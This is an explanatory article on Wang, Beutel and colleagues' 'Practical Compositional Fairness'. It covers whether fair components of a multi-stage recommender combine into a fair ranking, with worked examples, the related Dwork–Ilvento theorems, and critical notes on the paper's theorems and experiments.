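# Alex Beutel and "Practical Compositional Fairness" in recommender systems built from several models

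## The question, the paper and its two measures of fairness

A recommender system is software that picks items such as books, videos or posts and ranks them for a particular user. Large ones work in stages. In the first stage, called retrieval, fast programs cut the whole catalogue down to a much shorter list of candidates. Slower, more thorough models then score each candidate, and the system sorts the list by score. Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of options in real time, according to Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), far too many for the slower models to score one by one.

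The ranking stage rarely relies on a single prediction. A bookseller that sorted only by the predicted chance of a click would soon be promoting books with catchy covers, so it will also want to predict how much a reader will like the book after opening it. A *component* is one model in such a system that gives every item a score, such as the predicted chance of a click. The system ranks the items by a *composite score*, which a formula computes from the component scores.

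The order of a ranking largely decides who gets seen. If a social network ranks one group's posts too low, that group has less of a voice on it. A company can look for this problem in each component or in the finished ranking. A system has *per-component fairness* if each component, used alone to rank the items, meets a chosen measure of fairness. It has *end-to-end fairness* if the ranking by composite score meets the same measure. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) asks whether per-component fairness leads to end-to-end fairness. A system in which it does has *compositional fairness*. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento had already shown in 2018 that fair classifiers can combine into an unfair system. Wang and colleagues agree that nothing guarantees compositional fairness for rankings, but they found that it largely held on the data they tried, which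 included data from a production recommender.

The 2019 version has the subtitle "Understanding Fairness in Multi-Task ML Systems" and six authors, all at Google: Xuezhi Wang, Nithum Thain, Anu Sinha, Ed Chi, Jilin Chen and Alex Beutel. Flavien Prost joined them for the version that Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021) presented in March at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They changed the end of the subtitle to the narrower "Multi-Component Recommender Systems", which describes the work better because they study ranked lists throughout. Wang is the first author and Beutel the last. According to his curriculum vitae, Beutel was the research lead of Google's Responsible ML team until he moved to OpenAI in June 2023. He writes on his website that, as of December 2026, he leads OpenAI's Safety Research teams, which work on safety training, robustness, oversight, interpretability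 and model policy.

### Why anyone would fix the components separately

The obvious alternative is to leave the components alone and correct the final ranking, but there are objections to this, mostly practical. Each component has its own training data and its own target. Clicks are plentiful, while star ratings come only from people who clicked and then chose to rate. It makes sense to give these jobs to different teams, who can improve and release their models without waiting for each other. Instagram's recommendations run on more than 1,000 machine-learning models with different product goals, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). Retraining all of those as one model would be impractical. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that a company can control each component only independently of the others.

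The available tools fit that arrangement, because researchers built most of them for one model at a time. Some methods clean the data before training. Others add a penalty during training, so that the model minimises its ordinary ranking loss plus λ times a fairness loss, where λ sets how much fairness counts. One team can apply either kind to a single model. A third kind adjusts the output afterwards, so a company could in principle apply it to the final ranking. But these adjustments usually require the system to know which group every item belongs to when it ranks them, and companies seldom know this for demographic groups.

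*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2025) still describes fairness research as often centred on the individual model, although real recommenders consist of several models and stages.

As for the formula that joins the components, Wang and colleagues study multiplication:

f(x) = f₁(x) × f₂(x) × … × f_K(x)

Here x is an item, f₁ to f_K are the components and f(x) is the composite score. Multiplying is natural when one prediction depends on another. For example, if a bookseller counts a book nobody opens as a rating of zero, the expected rating from showing a book is the chance of a click times the expected rating *given* a click. Some other properties of the product matter for fairness. Doubling all the scores of one component doesn't change the final order, but adding a constant to them can. A score near zero in any one component pulls an item's composite score down, even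 if its other scores are high. For positive scores, ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms.

### The exposure gap

Wang and colleagues use two measures of fairness, and a verdict can depend on which one an auditor picks. The *exposure gap* is the difference between two groups' shares of the attention that positions in a ranking receive. The idea of measuring exposure comes from Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims, who offered several fairness goals based on it, including exposure in proportion to relevance. Wang and colleagues take the simplest version and leave relevance out. Each position has a weight u that stands for the attention it gets. A group's exposure is the sum of the weights of the positions its items occupy, and for groups A and B

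exposure gap = |Exposure(A) − Exposure(B)| / (Exposure(A) + Exposure(B)).

The result is 0 when the groups get equal exposure and 1 when one group gets all of it. Treating 0 as fair assumes that the groups are the same size. If A has four times as many items as B, one might call an 80/20 split fair, but that split has a gap of 0.6.

Exposure therefore depends on the weights, and the paper uses two forms of them. In the theory, every position in the top half of the list gets one weight and every position in the bottom half gets another. In the simplest case these are 1 and 0, and two groups of equal size have equal exposure exactly when each fills half of the positions in the top half. In the experiments on exposure, the weight is the rank to the power of minus 0.65, so it falls from 1 at position 1 to 0.64 at position 2 and 0.05 at position 100.

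The paper's opening example shows the difference in a hypothetical bookshop with four books, two by non-white authors and two by white authors. One component predicts the chance of a click, and the other predicts the rating after a click.

| | Book 1 (non-white author) | Book 2 (non-white author) | Book 3 (white author) | Book 4 (white author) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
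| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The click score ranks the books 2, 4, 3, 1, and the rating score ranks them 1, 3, 4, 2. Both rankings put the non-white authors first and last, with the two white authors in between. With two-level exposure, each group has one book in the top half, so each component has a gap of 0 and counts as fair. Ranking by the product of the two scores puts both white authors in the top half, which raises the gap to 1, the largest possible value.

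Each book's two scores add up to 0.5, and when two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is larger the closer they are to each other. Books 3 and 4 have middling scores on both components, so their products are higher than those of books 1 and 2, which each score high on one component and low on the other. Neither component's ranking shows this difference between the groups, because it depends on how the two scores are paired in each book.

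With the power weights, the same four books no longer strictly show fair components producing an unfair combined ranking, because the components are not exactly fair. In each component's ranking, the non-white authors hold positions 1 and 4, worth 1 + 0.41 = 1.41, and the white authors hold positions 2 and 3, worth 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13. The gap is 0.28 / 2.53, or about 0.11, in favour of the non-white authors. In the product ranking, the white authors have 1.64 and the non-white authors 0.90, a gap of about 0.29 in favour of the white authors.

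How much this matters is debatable. Under the power weights, the smallest gap that any strict ordering of four books can have is 0.11 and the largest is 0.29, so multiplication still takes the bookshop from the best available split to the worst. A longer list would allow a more even split. The example still works as an illustration, but whether its components pass depends on the exposure function and on how much tolerance an auditor allows. The absolute value in the formula also hides the direction of the bias, so someone who saw only the figures 0.11 and 0.29 would probably conclude that the product had made an existing bias worse, when it had reversed it.

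### The pairwise accuracy gap

The second measure brings in what users want, or at least what they click. Take a pair of items, one from each group, of which the user clicked one and not the other. The system gets the pair right if it ranks the clicked item higher. The *pairwise accuracy gap* is how much more often it gets such pairs right when the clicked item is from one group rather than the other:

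pairwise accuracy gap = |P(f(a) > f(b) given that the user clicked a and not b) − P(f(b) > f(a) given that the user clicked b and not a)|

where a is an item from group A, b an item from group B, and P is a probability over such pairs.

Beutel, Chen and nine colleagues at Google had introduced this way of measuring fairness shortly before, in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), presented at the data-mining conference KDD. Users mostly click what a system has already placed high, so ordinary click records partly reflect the old ranking. To get comparisons that the old ranking had not biased, the researchers ran an experiment on a small percentage of requests. The system drew two candidates at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order, and the researchers used clicks on either one to compare the two.

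They also had a reason for separating pairs within a group from pairs across groups. Imagine three items from group A and three from group B. In one case the user clicks A1 and the ranking is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3. In another the user clicks B1 and the ranking is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. In both cases the clicked item ranks above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is the same. But A1 ranks above two of the three items in the opposite group, while B1 ranks above none. Only the comparison across groups detects this difference, and Wang and colleagues adopted that comparison. Beutel and colleagues also compared clicked items that had led to the same amount of engagement afterwards, such as reading time or purchases, so that the measure would not reward clickbait. Wang and colleagues left out this refinement, so the formula above treats all clicks the same.

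The KDD paper also shows what a single team can do when it controls the whole system. The ranker was one neural network with several outputs, and the researchers knew the formula that combined them, so they could add a training penalty on the composite score. The penalty applied whenever the model's success at telling clicked from unclicked items correlated with the clicked item's group. Before the change, pairwise accuracy across groups was 35.6% higher for ordinary items than for a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of all items. Afterwards it was 2.6% higher, and overall engagement stayed about level in most live experiments. Compositional fairness becomes a pressing question when the outputs belong to separate models and teams, so that nobody has this control.

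A ranking's exposure can look proportionate even when the ranking fails the pairwise test. Before the fix, the same production system ranked each group's items higher in cross-group pairs about as often as users preferred them, yet the 35.6% advantage was still present. To close the pairwise gap, the new model had to rank subgroup items higher more often than expected from their click rate alone.

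The exposure gap does not depend on whether anyone wants the items, so a company could reduce it to zero by promoting books that nobody reads. The pairwise gap treats every click as a sign of real interest, including clicks that reflect a misleading title or a user's prejudice. It also requires click data, so it cannot be computed for the four books, which have none. A randomly shuffled list would, on average, do well on both measures, so neither can show whether the recommendations are any good.

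### What lies outside the paper

Wang and colleagues model a single ranking stage, which multiplies the component scores of candidates already retrieved and sorts the candidates by the product. Their analysis doesn't cover retrieval, so the ranking could have a gap of zero even if retrieval had dropped most of the non-white authors' books. Beutel and colleagues had raised this problem in the KDD paper, where they assumed that retrieval was "fair" in some sense and called for research on how bias in retrieval carries through to the final ranking.

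Systems also rearrange the list after scoring. The social network X released the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* explains that later steps in that code lower the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Either step could open or close a gap between groups without any change to a component. The analysis also omits feedback. The ranking determines what people can click, and those clicks become training data, so a small gap could grow or shrink over later rounds of training.

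Not every system multiplies its scores. X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, which means a sum. If the bookshop used a sum with equal weights, all four books would tie at 0.5, and with unequal positive weights the order would go back to one non-white author at each end. Adding is no safer in general, because adding the logarithms of the bookshop's scores would give exactly the same order as multiplying the scores. Platforms also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out about an earlier release of the same company's code. New weights can abruptly change the composite ranking even if no component has changed since its team last tested it.

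## Why fair components guarantee nothing, and when they suffice

### Two fair advertisers and one slot

A team may learn little about a whole system from a good test result for its own component, even if nothing in the system changes after the test. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) made the general case in *Fairness Under Composition*, working mostly with *individual fairness*, a standard that compares people instead of groups. In their paper, a classifier is a program that gives each person a yes or a no, usually with some randomness. For each task, such as showing a job ad, a metric sets a distance between any two people, from 0, for people equally suited to the task, to a maximum of 1. A classifier is individually fair if any two people's chances of a yes differ by no more than the distance between them. Two people equally suited to a job must therefore have the same chance of seeing the ad for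 it.

Suppose two advertisers compete for the only ad space on a web page. An employer bids with probability 0.5 for each of two people who are equally suited to the job. A seller of household goods bids with probability 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, which is fair for the seller's own task if its metric puts the two at least 0.6 apart. The seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid, and a person sees the job ad only if the employer bids and the seller does not. If the bids are independent, we can multiply the probability that the seller doesn't bid by the probability that the employer does, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for the first person and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the second. The second person is therefore four times as likely to see the job ad, even though the two are equally suited to the job and each advertiser's bidding is fair for its own task.

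Changing the rule for ties doesn't remove the problem. If a coin flip decides ties, the chances of seeing the job ad become 0.3 and 0.45. If the employer always wins ties, both people see the job ad with probability 0.5, but the seller's ad can then be shown unfairly. Of two people equally interested in household goods, the one better suited to the job will see the seller's ad less often.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that this problem is general. For any two tasks whose metrics each put at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1, and for any tie-breaking rule, there are classifiers that are individually fair alone but unfair once the tasks compete. When one task always wins, the proof uses the same argument as the example. It takes two people who are equal for the losing task but unequal for the winning one. The winning classifier selects one of them more often, so the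 losing task gets that person less often, even if its own classifier treats the two equally.

The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist. To get a sense of how often this happens, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students with random suitability for a seminar and for a free pizza lunch at the same hour. They trained an individually fair classifier for each event and allowed each student at most one invitation. An event that always won ties was unaffected. For the others, between 14% and 42% of pairs of students ended up with chances further apart than the metric allowed, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The average excess was small, between 0.03 and 0.07. Because the students were simulated, these figures don't carry over to real markets. Dwork and Ilvento also cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, which found that a job ad meant to be gender-neutral can reach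 people unevenly because other advertisers compete harder for some of them.

### Equal averages and unequal products

A recommender multiplies its scores instead of auctioning a slot, so Dwork and Ilvento's college admissions examples are a closer match. Suppose everyone in group A has a 0.75 chance of admission to each of two colleges. In group B, half the students are certain to be admitted to both, and the other half have a 0.5 chance at each. Each college admits 75% of each group, so each passes a test of equal admission rates. But 93.75% of group A get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of group B.

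If a student instead needs a yes from both an admissions office and a financial aid office, the same probabilities give group B the better chance, 62.5% against 56.25% for group A. When the offices decide independently, a student's chance of two yeses is p × p′, so a group's success rate is the average of that product over its members. This average equals the product of the two offices' average probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far high values of p go together with high values of p′. Testing each office alone can show that the averages match across groups, but not whether the covariances do. A difference in covariance also made the bookshop's combined ranking unfair, even though both of its component rankings were fair.

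### Parts that look unfair, and a remedy

A component can also fail a fairness test when the whole system would pass. Suppose the employer learns how the seller bids. The seller leaves the first person free with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8. The employer keeps bidding for the first person with probability 0.5 and cuts its probability of bidding for the second to 0.125. Both people now see the job ad with probability 0.1. An auditor who looked only at the employer would find that it bids four times as often for the first person, though both are equally suited to the job.

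Dwork and Ilvento give this as a general procedure. If an earlier step lets each person w through with probability q_w, and q_min is the lowest of these probabilities, the later classifier considers a person w who gets through only with probability q_min / q_w. Everyone's final chance is then q_min times what the classifier alone would have given them. The procedure requires q_min to be above zero, and it can be wasteful. In the example, the second person's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the first person gains nothing. The procedure also stops working as soon as the seller changes its bids.

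Their other remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, requires no knowledge of the competitor. The platform picks one task at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and runs only that task's classifier. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both people see the job ad with probability 0.25. The remedy also works for group fairness, but it leaves many slots empty because the platform doesn't turn to the other advertiser when the chosen one declines to bid. In the student simulation, it cut the value of the invitations by about half, or by about 40% after Dwork and Ilvento raised everyone's chances to compensate.

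A recommender could copy the idea by ranking each request with one randomly chosen component. If every component has a gap of zero, the mixture has a gap of zero on average. But the bookseller would again promote books with catchy covers on half of its requests.

Dwork and Ilvento concluded that nobody can judge whether a classifier is fair without knowing a good deal about the system around it. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) narrowed down what one has to know for systems that first select a set of people and then score them. They designed selection steps that stay fair under a range of scoring policies, so the team in charge of selection needs to know the range but not the exact policy.

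Researchers still rely on the 2018 result. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems in which a language model answers from documents found by a search component. It cites Dwork and Ilvento to argue that making the final output fair requires correcting only one component, the reranker, rather than all of them. Their theorem doesn't support either approach over the other. The paper's own measurements support its argument better, because changing the reranker alone reduced the unfairness of the output.

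Recent work on language models that confer with each other gives some evidence on how well a system's bias can be predicted from its components. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had trios of models discuss whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured how much their accuracy differed between men and women. The models in one trio had gaps of 0.108 to 0.115 alone and 0.133 or 0.136 together, depending on the discussion format. In another trio, the gaps were 0.095 to 0.109 alone and 0.092 or 0.077 together. Each test covered 488 people, so a change of 0.02 amounts to a handful of answers. Across all the trios and two datasets, discussion slightly reduced the typical gap on most measures, but it occasionally made a gap several times larger. These results suggest that an auditor could not have worked out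 a trio's gap from its members' gaps. They don't test whether fair components make a fair system, because the models were biased to begin with.

### Rankings have the same problem

Wang and colleagues showed that rankings, which use finer scores than the yes-or-no decisions Dwork and Ilvento studied, are no safer. The bookshop example proves this for exposure. The 2019 version of their paper also gives a general form of the example, in which the gap stays at 1 however close together the scores are.

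For the pairwise accuracy gap they give a separate counterexample, with two clicked and two unclicked items in each group:

| | A, clicked | B, not clicked | B, clicked | A, not clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Second component | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Product | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 1, 16 | 6, 6 |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which a clicked item outscores an unclicked item from the other group. In both components, a clicked item with a score of 4 outscores both unclicked items in the other group, and one with a score of 1 outscores neither. Each component therefore has an accuracy of 0.5 for both groups, and a gap of zero. In the product, A's clicked items both score 4 and B's unclicked items score 6, so the accuracy for A is 0. One of B's clicked items scores 16 and outscores both of A's unclicked items, and the other scores 1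 and outscores neither. The accuracy for B is still 0.5, so the product has a gap of 0.5.

The groups differ in how their scores pair up. Each of group A's clicked items scores high on one component and low on the other, while each of group B's scores high on both or low on both.

### Theorem 1: symmetric scores

Wang and colleagues then looked for conditions that rule such cases out. Their first theorem assumes two components, two groups of equal size, and two-level exposure. It uses the logarithms of the scores, which add where the scores multiply. A component is then fair if both groups have the same median log score, because half of each group lies above that median, so the groups share the top half equally.

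According to the theorem, two fair components give a fair product if, within each group, the log scores of the first component, the log scores of the second, and their sums are all symmetrically distributed. Averages always add, even where medians don't, and the two are equal in a symmetric distribution, so the median of the sums is the sum of the two medians. Both groups have the same two medians, so they also have the same median sum. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the items, so the groups have the same median product as well.

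The symmetry of the sums has to be a separate condition, as a small example with three items per group makes clear:

| | First component | Second component | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | ½, 1, 2 | ½, 2, 1 | ¼, 2, 2 |
| Group B | ½, 1, 2 | 2, 1, ½ | 1, 1, 1 |

Each component gives both groups the same scores, and the logarithms of those scores are symmetric around zero. But when the scores are multiplied, group A's products are lopsided, with a median of 2 against B's 1. A takes two of the top three places, so the exposure gap is 1/3. This lopsidedness cannot occur if the two components are independent within each group, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the sum of two independent symmetric quantities is symmetric.

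The theorem covers only two-level exposure. Suppose A's scores pair up so that its products are ¼, 1 and 4, while B's are still 1, 1 and 1. All the theorem's conditions now hold, and if ties are broken at random, each group gets half of the top-half places on average. But A always has first place, so the power weights give it more exposure, with a gap of about 0.12, although neither component favours either group on average. The same effect appears on a larger scale in the paper's synthetic data.

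Wang and colleagues also attach a caveat to the theorem about even sample sizes, which matters in the bookshop example. Any two numbers are symmetric around their midpoint, so the four books meet all the symmetry conditions, yet the product is unfair. With only two books per group, a component can split the top half evenly while the groups' median log scores differ. In a long list, the two middle scores are usually so close that this hardly matters.

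Logarithms also require positive scores. Shifting scores to make them positive preserves each component's ranking but can change the product's, although Wang and colleagues write that it leaves the overall ranking unchanged. An example in the 2019 version of their paper shows this. Group A's items score (−1, −1) and (1, 1) on the two components, and group B's score (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A's products are both 1 and B's are both −1, so A's items rank above B's. After adding 2 to every score, A's products are 1 and 9 and B's are both 3, so A's items rank first and last. A company that shifts its scores to apply the theorem may therefore test a different ranking from the one its users see.

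### Theorem 2: a sum that should be an average

The second theorem concerns the pairwise accuracy gap. For a clicked item and an unclicked item from the other group, let Z₀ be the clicked item's log score minus the unclicked item's in the first component, and Z₁ the same difference in the second. A component ranks the pair correctly if its difference is positive, and the product does so if Z₀ + Z₁ is positive. The theorem says that two fair components give a fair product if the following holds both when the clicked item is from A and when it is from B:

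P(Z₀ + Z₁ > 0) = P(Z₀ > 0) + P(Z₁ > 0)

The left side is the product's pairwise accuracy, and the right side is the sum of the two components' accuracies. If the components are fair, the right side is the same for both groups, so the left side is too, and the gap is zero.

That argument is valid, but hardly any useful system could meet the condition as printed. A coin toss gets half of the pairs correct, so if both components do better than that, the right side is greater than 1, which no probability can be. The formula also conflicts with the paper's remark that a perfect match on the signs of Z₀ and Z₁ satisfies it. If the signs always match and each component gets 70% of pairs correct, the product also gets 70% correct, and the condition becomes 0.7 = 1.4.

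Wang and colleagues probably meant the average:

P(Z₀ + Z₁ > 0) = ½ [P(Z₀ > 0) + P(Z₁ > 0)]

When the signs match, both sides equal 0.7, as the remark requires. The same proof works, with a factor of one half on the right side for both groups.

The corrected condition has a simple meaning. If both components rank a pair correctly, so does the product, and if both get it wrong, the product does too. When they disagree, the one with the larger difference in log score decides. Let d be the share of pairs on which the components disagree and w the share of those disagreements that the correct component wins. Leaving ties aside,

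accuracy of the product = average accuracy of the components + d × (w − ½)

The corrected condition therefore holds if the components never disagree or if the product follows the correct one in exactly half of the disagreements. In either case, the product is only as accurate as a component picked at random for each request. A company presumably combines components to do better than that, so a good system will often fail the condition. Such a system can still be fair if d × (w − ½) is the same for both groups.

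For two fair components, the gap of the product is therefore the difference between the two groups' values of d × (w − ½). In the counterexample, when the clicked item is from A, the components disagree on every pair and the wrong one always wins, so the value is −0.5. When the clicked item is from B, they never disagree, so the value is 0. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the average of the two groups' values of d. If two fair components disagree on 10% of pairs for each group, their product has a gap of at most 0.1. This fits the argument by Wang and colleagues that correlation between components makes the theorem's conditions easier to meet. Most components were correlated in the production recommender they studied.

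### Checking the conditions

The theorems assume conditions on how scores are distributed, and practitioners need data to check whether a given system meets them. To check symmetry for Theorem 1, Wang and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or a kernel two-sample test, both of which assess whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. An analyst can subtract the median from each log score and compare the results with their negatives. With few items, passing such a test is weak evidence of symmetry, because the test may have missed a real asymmetry.

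A team cannot check either theorem's conditions using only its own component's scores, because the conditions depend on how different components' scores pair up on the same items. Anyone who collects those scores to check the conditions can also multiply them and measure the composite ranking's gap directly.

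## The case for fixing components one at a time

Wang and colleagues don't think the counterexamples settle what a company should do, because a company can measure its own scores. If fixing the components closes most of the gap on those scores, the teams can keep working separately.

### The counterfactual test

The gap of the composite ranking shows a company whether it has a problem, but not which team should act. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a *counterfactual test*, an offline calculation of what the end-to-end gap would be if the company made one or more components fair. They simulate a fair component mainly by *distribution matching*, which replaces one group's scores with those of equally placed items in the other group. For two groups of equal size, the test works like this:

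1. Multiply the component scores of every item, rank the items by the product and measure the gap.
2. Pick one component and sort each group's items by its score.
3. Give group B's top item the score of group A's top item, B's second item the score of A's second, and so on down the list.
4. Multiply these new scores by the unchanged scores of the other components, rank the items again and measure the new gap.
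5. Restore the original scores and repeat for each of the other components. Then match all the components at once.

The fall in the gap at step 4 estimates how much the whole system would improve if one team fixed its component, and the company can get this estimate before retraining anything. Step 5 has to include the joint test because biases can cancel out. If one component doubles all of group A's scores and another halves them, the product of their scores is unaffected, and a team that corrected only its own component would create a gap.

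In the bookshop, matching both components gives Book 3 the scores 0.1 and 0.4 and Book 4 the scores 0.4 and 0.1. All four products are then 0.04, which removes the unfairness. But under two-level exposure, both components already had a gap of zero before matching. Matching equalises the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so it is a stricter condition than per-component fairness. A good result in the test is evidence that matched components combine well, which is a narrower claim than that fair components do. Even matching does not guarantee a fair product. In the earlier example with three items per group, both groups had identical scores on each component, and the product still had a gap of 1/3.

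### Synthetic scores

Wang and colleagues first tried the test on artificial data, with two components and 1,000 items per group. Group A's scores average 10 on the first component and 5 on the second, and group B's average 9 and 4. All the scores follow Gaussian distributions. In one dataset, the two components are independent within each group. In the other, group B's scores are anti-correlated, so an item that scores high on one component tends to score low on the other. The table gives the exposure gap with the power weights and includes a second kind of fix, normalisation.

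| Change to the scores | Gap, independent scores | Gap, anti-correlated scores in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.540 |
| First component matched | 0.487 | 0.521 |
| Second component matched | 0.371 | 0.464 |
| Both matched | 0.037 | 0.252 |
| First component normalised | 0.094 | 0.231 |
| Second component normalised | 0.094 | 0.153 |
| Both normalised | 0.029 | 0.390 |

With independent scores, matching one component narrows the gap only a little, but matching both nearly removes it. The remaining gap of 0.037 favours group B and is probably due to chance. The first of the 2,000 positions gets about 2.6% of all the exposure, so the gap depends partly on which group happens to get the top few places.

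With anti-correlated scores, almost half of the gap remains. Wang and colleagues attribute this to broken symmetry, since their first theorem requires symmetric log scores and symmetric sums. That explanation doesn't fit the data they generated. The sum of two jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, and therefore symmetric, however strongly the two are correlated. These scores also vary so little around their averages that their logarithms are close to Gaussian too. The theorem's conditions therefore roughly hold. Its conclusion does too, because after matching, each group should fill about half of the top half of the list.

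The gap comes from the spread of the products. Both groups' products centre on about 50 after matching, but their standard deviation is about 5.6 in group A and 3.7 in group B, roughly two thirds as much. In group B a high score on one component tends to meet a low score on the other, which pulls the products towards the middle. Around 40 of A's 1,000 items should score above 60, compared with about two of B's. Group A also takes most of the places at the very bottom, but the power weights give so much exposure to the top that A comes out well ahead. (These figures assume a standard deviation of 0.5 for every score except B's first, which the anti-correlation makes wider. The 2019 version prints 0.1 for B's second score, but the anti-correlation would then be too weak to leave a gap anywhere near 0.25.)

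Whether the matched system counts as fair depends on how far down the list users look. The groups do about equally well if users read half the list, but group B barely appears if they look only at the first screen.

### Why normalisation misleads

*Distribution normalisation* is a simpler fix. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues found it much more effective than matching when they fixed only one component of the independent dataset, and the table seems to support this.

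But normalised scores centre on zero, so about half are negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. An item one standard deviation below average on both components gets a product of 1, the same as an item one standard deviation above average on both. If only one component is normalised, an item with a negative normalised score moves down when its score on the other component rises, because the product becomes more negative.

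Normalising one component appeared to work because the test largely changed what the system ranks by. Normalised scores run from about −3 to 3, while most of the second component's original scores lie between 3 and 6. When Wang and colleagues normalised the first component, the order came to depend mostly on that component, so the biased second one lost most of its influence and the gap fell.

In the anti-correlated dataset, normalising both components leaves a larger gap than normalising either one alone. Group A's two scores are independent, so their product is positive half the time. Group B's two scores usually have opposite signs, so their product is positive only about a quarter of the time. Group A therefore dominates the top of the list again.

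The 2019 version of the paper suggests adding a constant to make all the scores positive. This would remove the sign problem, but neither version reports doing it in the experiments. The choice of constant would also affect the result, because a very large one makes ranking by the product almost the same as ranking by the sum. The matching results are a better guide to what fair components would do.

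### Credit records with a coding error

Wang and colleagues used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan records from the 1970s. They ranked people by the product of four attributes: loan amount, age, number of credits at the bank and number of dependants. They then compared the exposure of men and women, cutting the larger group to the size of the smaller. Matching a single attribute reduced the gap from 0.216 to between 0.170 and 0.197. Matching loan amount and age together reduced it to 0.130, and matching all four reduced it to 0.071, about a third of the original gap.

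The four components are raw facts about borrowers, not models, and there is little reason to think that their product measures credit risk. To "fix" age in this test means to give one person the age of another. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, the loan amounts also come from an unknown transformation of the original amounts that kept their order. This does not affect a ranking by amount alone, but it can change a ranking by a product.

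The comparison between men and women has a worse problem. The dataset combines sex and marital status in a single variable with four codes, and the original documentation describes each code as covering only one sex. Ulrike Grömping found in 2019 that this is wrong, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. According to the corrected release, sex "cannot be recovered" from the variable.

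Wang and colleagues report 310 women and 690 men. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, gives corrected figures for these groups. The shared code covers 31.0% of the records, which matches the 310 "women", so an unknown number of them are single men. The other three codes make up the 690 "men", but one of those codes stands for single women, so all 92 people (9.2% of the records) whom the dataset clearly identifies as single women are counted as men.

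Many other researchers made the same mistake, and the survey advises treating any experiment that extracts sex from this dataset as "noisy at best". The mistake doesn't affect the arithmetic of the test, since one can match scores between any two groups. The result still shows that matching four skewed or coarse attributes can remove most of an exposure gap between two sets of records, but it provides no evidence about men and women.

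### A production recommender

The strongest evidence comes from a large, unnamed recommender system in real use. It multiplies a predicted chance of a click by two predictions of user satisfaction. The table shows what happened to the pairwise accuracy gap when Wang and colleagues matched each component's scores between the groups. Accuracy for group A means accuracy on pairs in which the user clicked A's item.

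| Component matched | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.586 | 0.741 | 0.155 |
| Click | 0.620 | 0.708 | 0.089 |
| First satisfaction score | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.076 |
| Second satisfaction score | 0.602 | 0.727 | 0.125 |
| All three | 0.678 | 0.655 | 0.024 |

A component's own gap was a poor guide to how much fixing it would reduce the overall gap. The click component had a gap of 0.102 and the second satisfaction component had a gap of 0.108, yet matching the click component reduced the overall gap by more than twice as much. Prioritizing the component with the larger gap would have been the worse choice, and the counterfactual test would have shown this in advance.

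With all three components matched, accuracy rose by about nine points for group A and fell by about nine points for group B, so the average hardly changed. Beutel and colleagues report a similar pattern in their KDD paper, where closing the gap lowered accuracy for the group that had been ahead.

The change also reversed the gap, from group B being ahead by 0.155 to group A being ahead by 0.024, a total shift of 0.178. The three separate fixes moved the gap by 0.066, 0.078 and 0.030, a total of 0.174, so on this system a company could almost have predicted the joint result by adding up the separate ones. It couldn't have done so in the synthetic data with independent scores, where the two separate fixes reduced the gap by 0.2 in total and the joint fix reduced it by more than 0.5.

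Wang and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of matching. One matched clicked items with clicked items and unclicked with unclicked. The other matched the difference in score between the clicked and unclicked items in each pair. Across all three methods, fixing a single component left a gap of 0.074 to 0.126, and fixing every component left a gap of 0.022 to 0.024.

Matching the differences within pairs is the only method that brought each component's gap to exactly zero, so it comes closest to a direct test of compositional fairness. The product still favoured group A by 0.022, so strictly speaking compositional fairness failed on this system too, though the gap was small compared with the original. The method also raised the accuracy for A to 0.763 and left B's at 0.741. This doesn't show that a real system could help one group without hurting the other, because the calculation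 used the clicks to decide which scores to change, and a real system has to rank items before anyone clicks.

### Retraining the components

Distribution matching simulates a perfect fix. A real team would have to retrain its model, and the result would be less exact. The 2021 version of the paper therefore adds an experiment in which Wang and colleagues retrained the production system's components with a penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It relies on a similarity function that is close to 1 for two nearly equal scores and close to 0 for two very different ones:

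MMD = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both groups' scores have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. Training with the MMD as the fairness loss makes the score distributions more similar but reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

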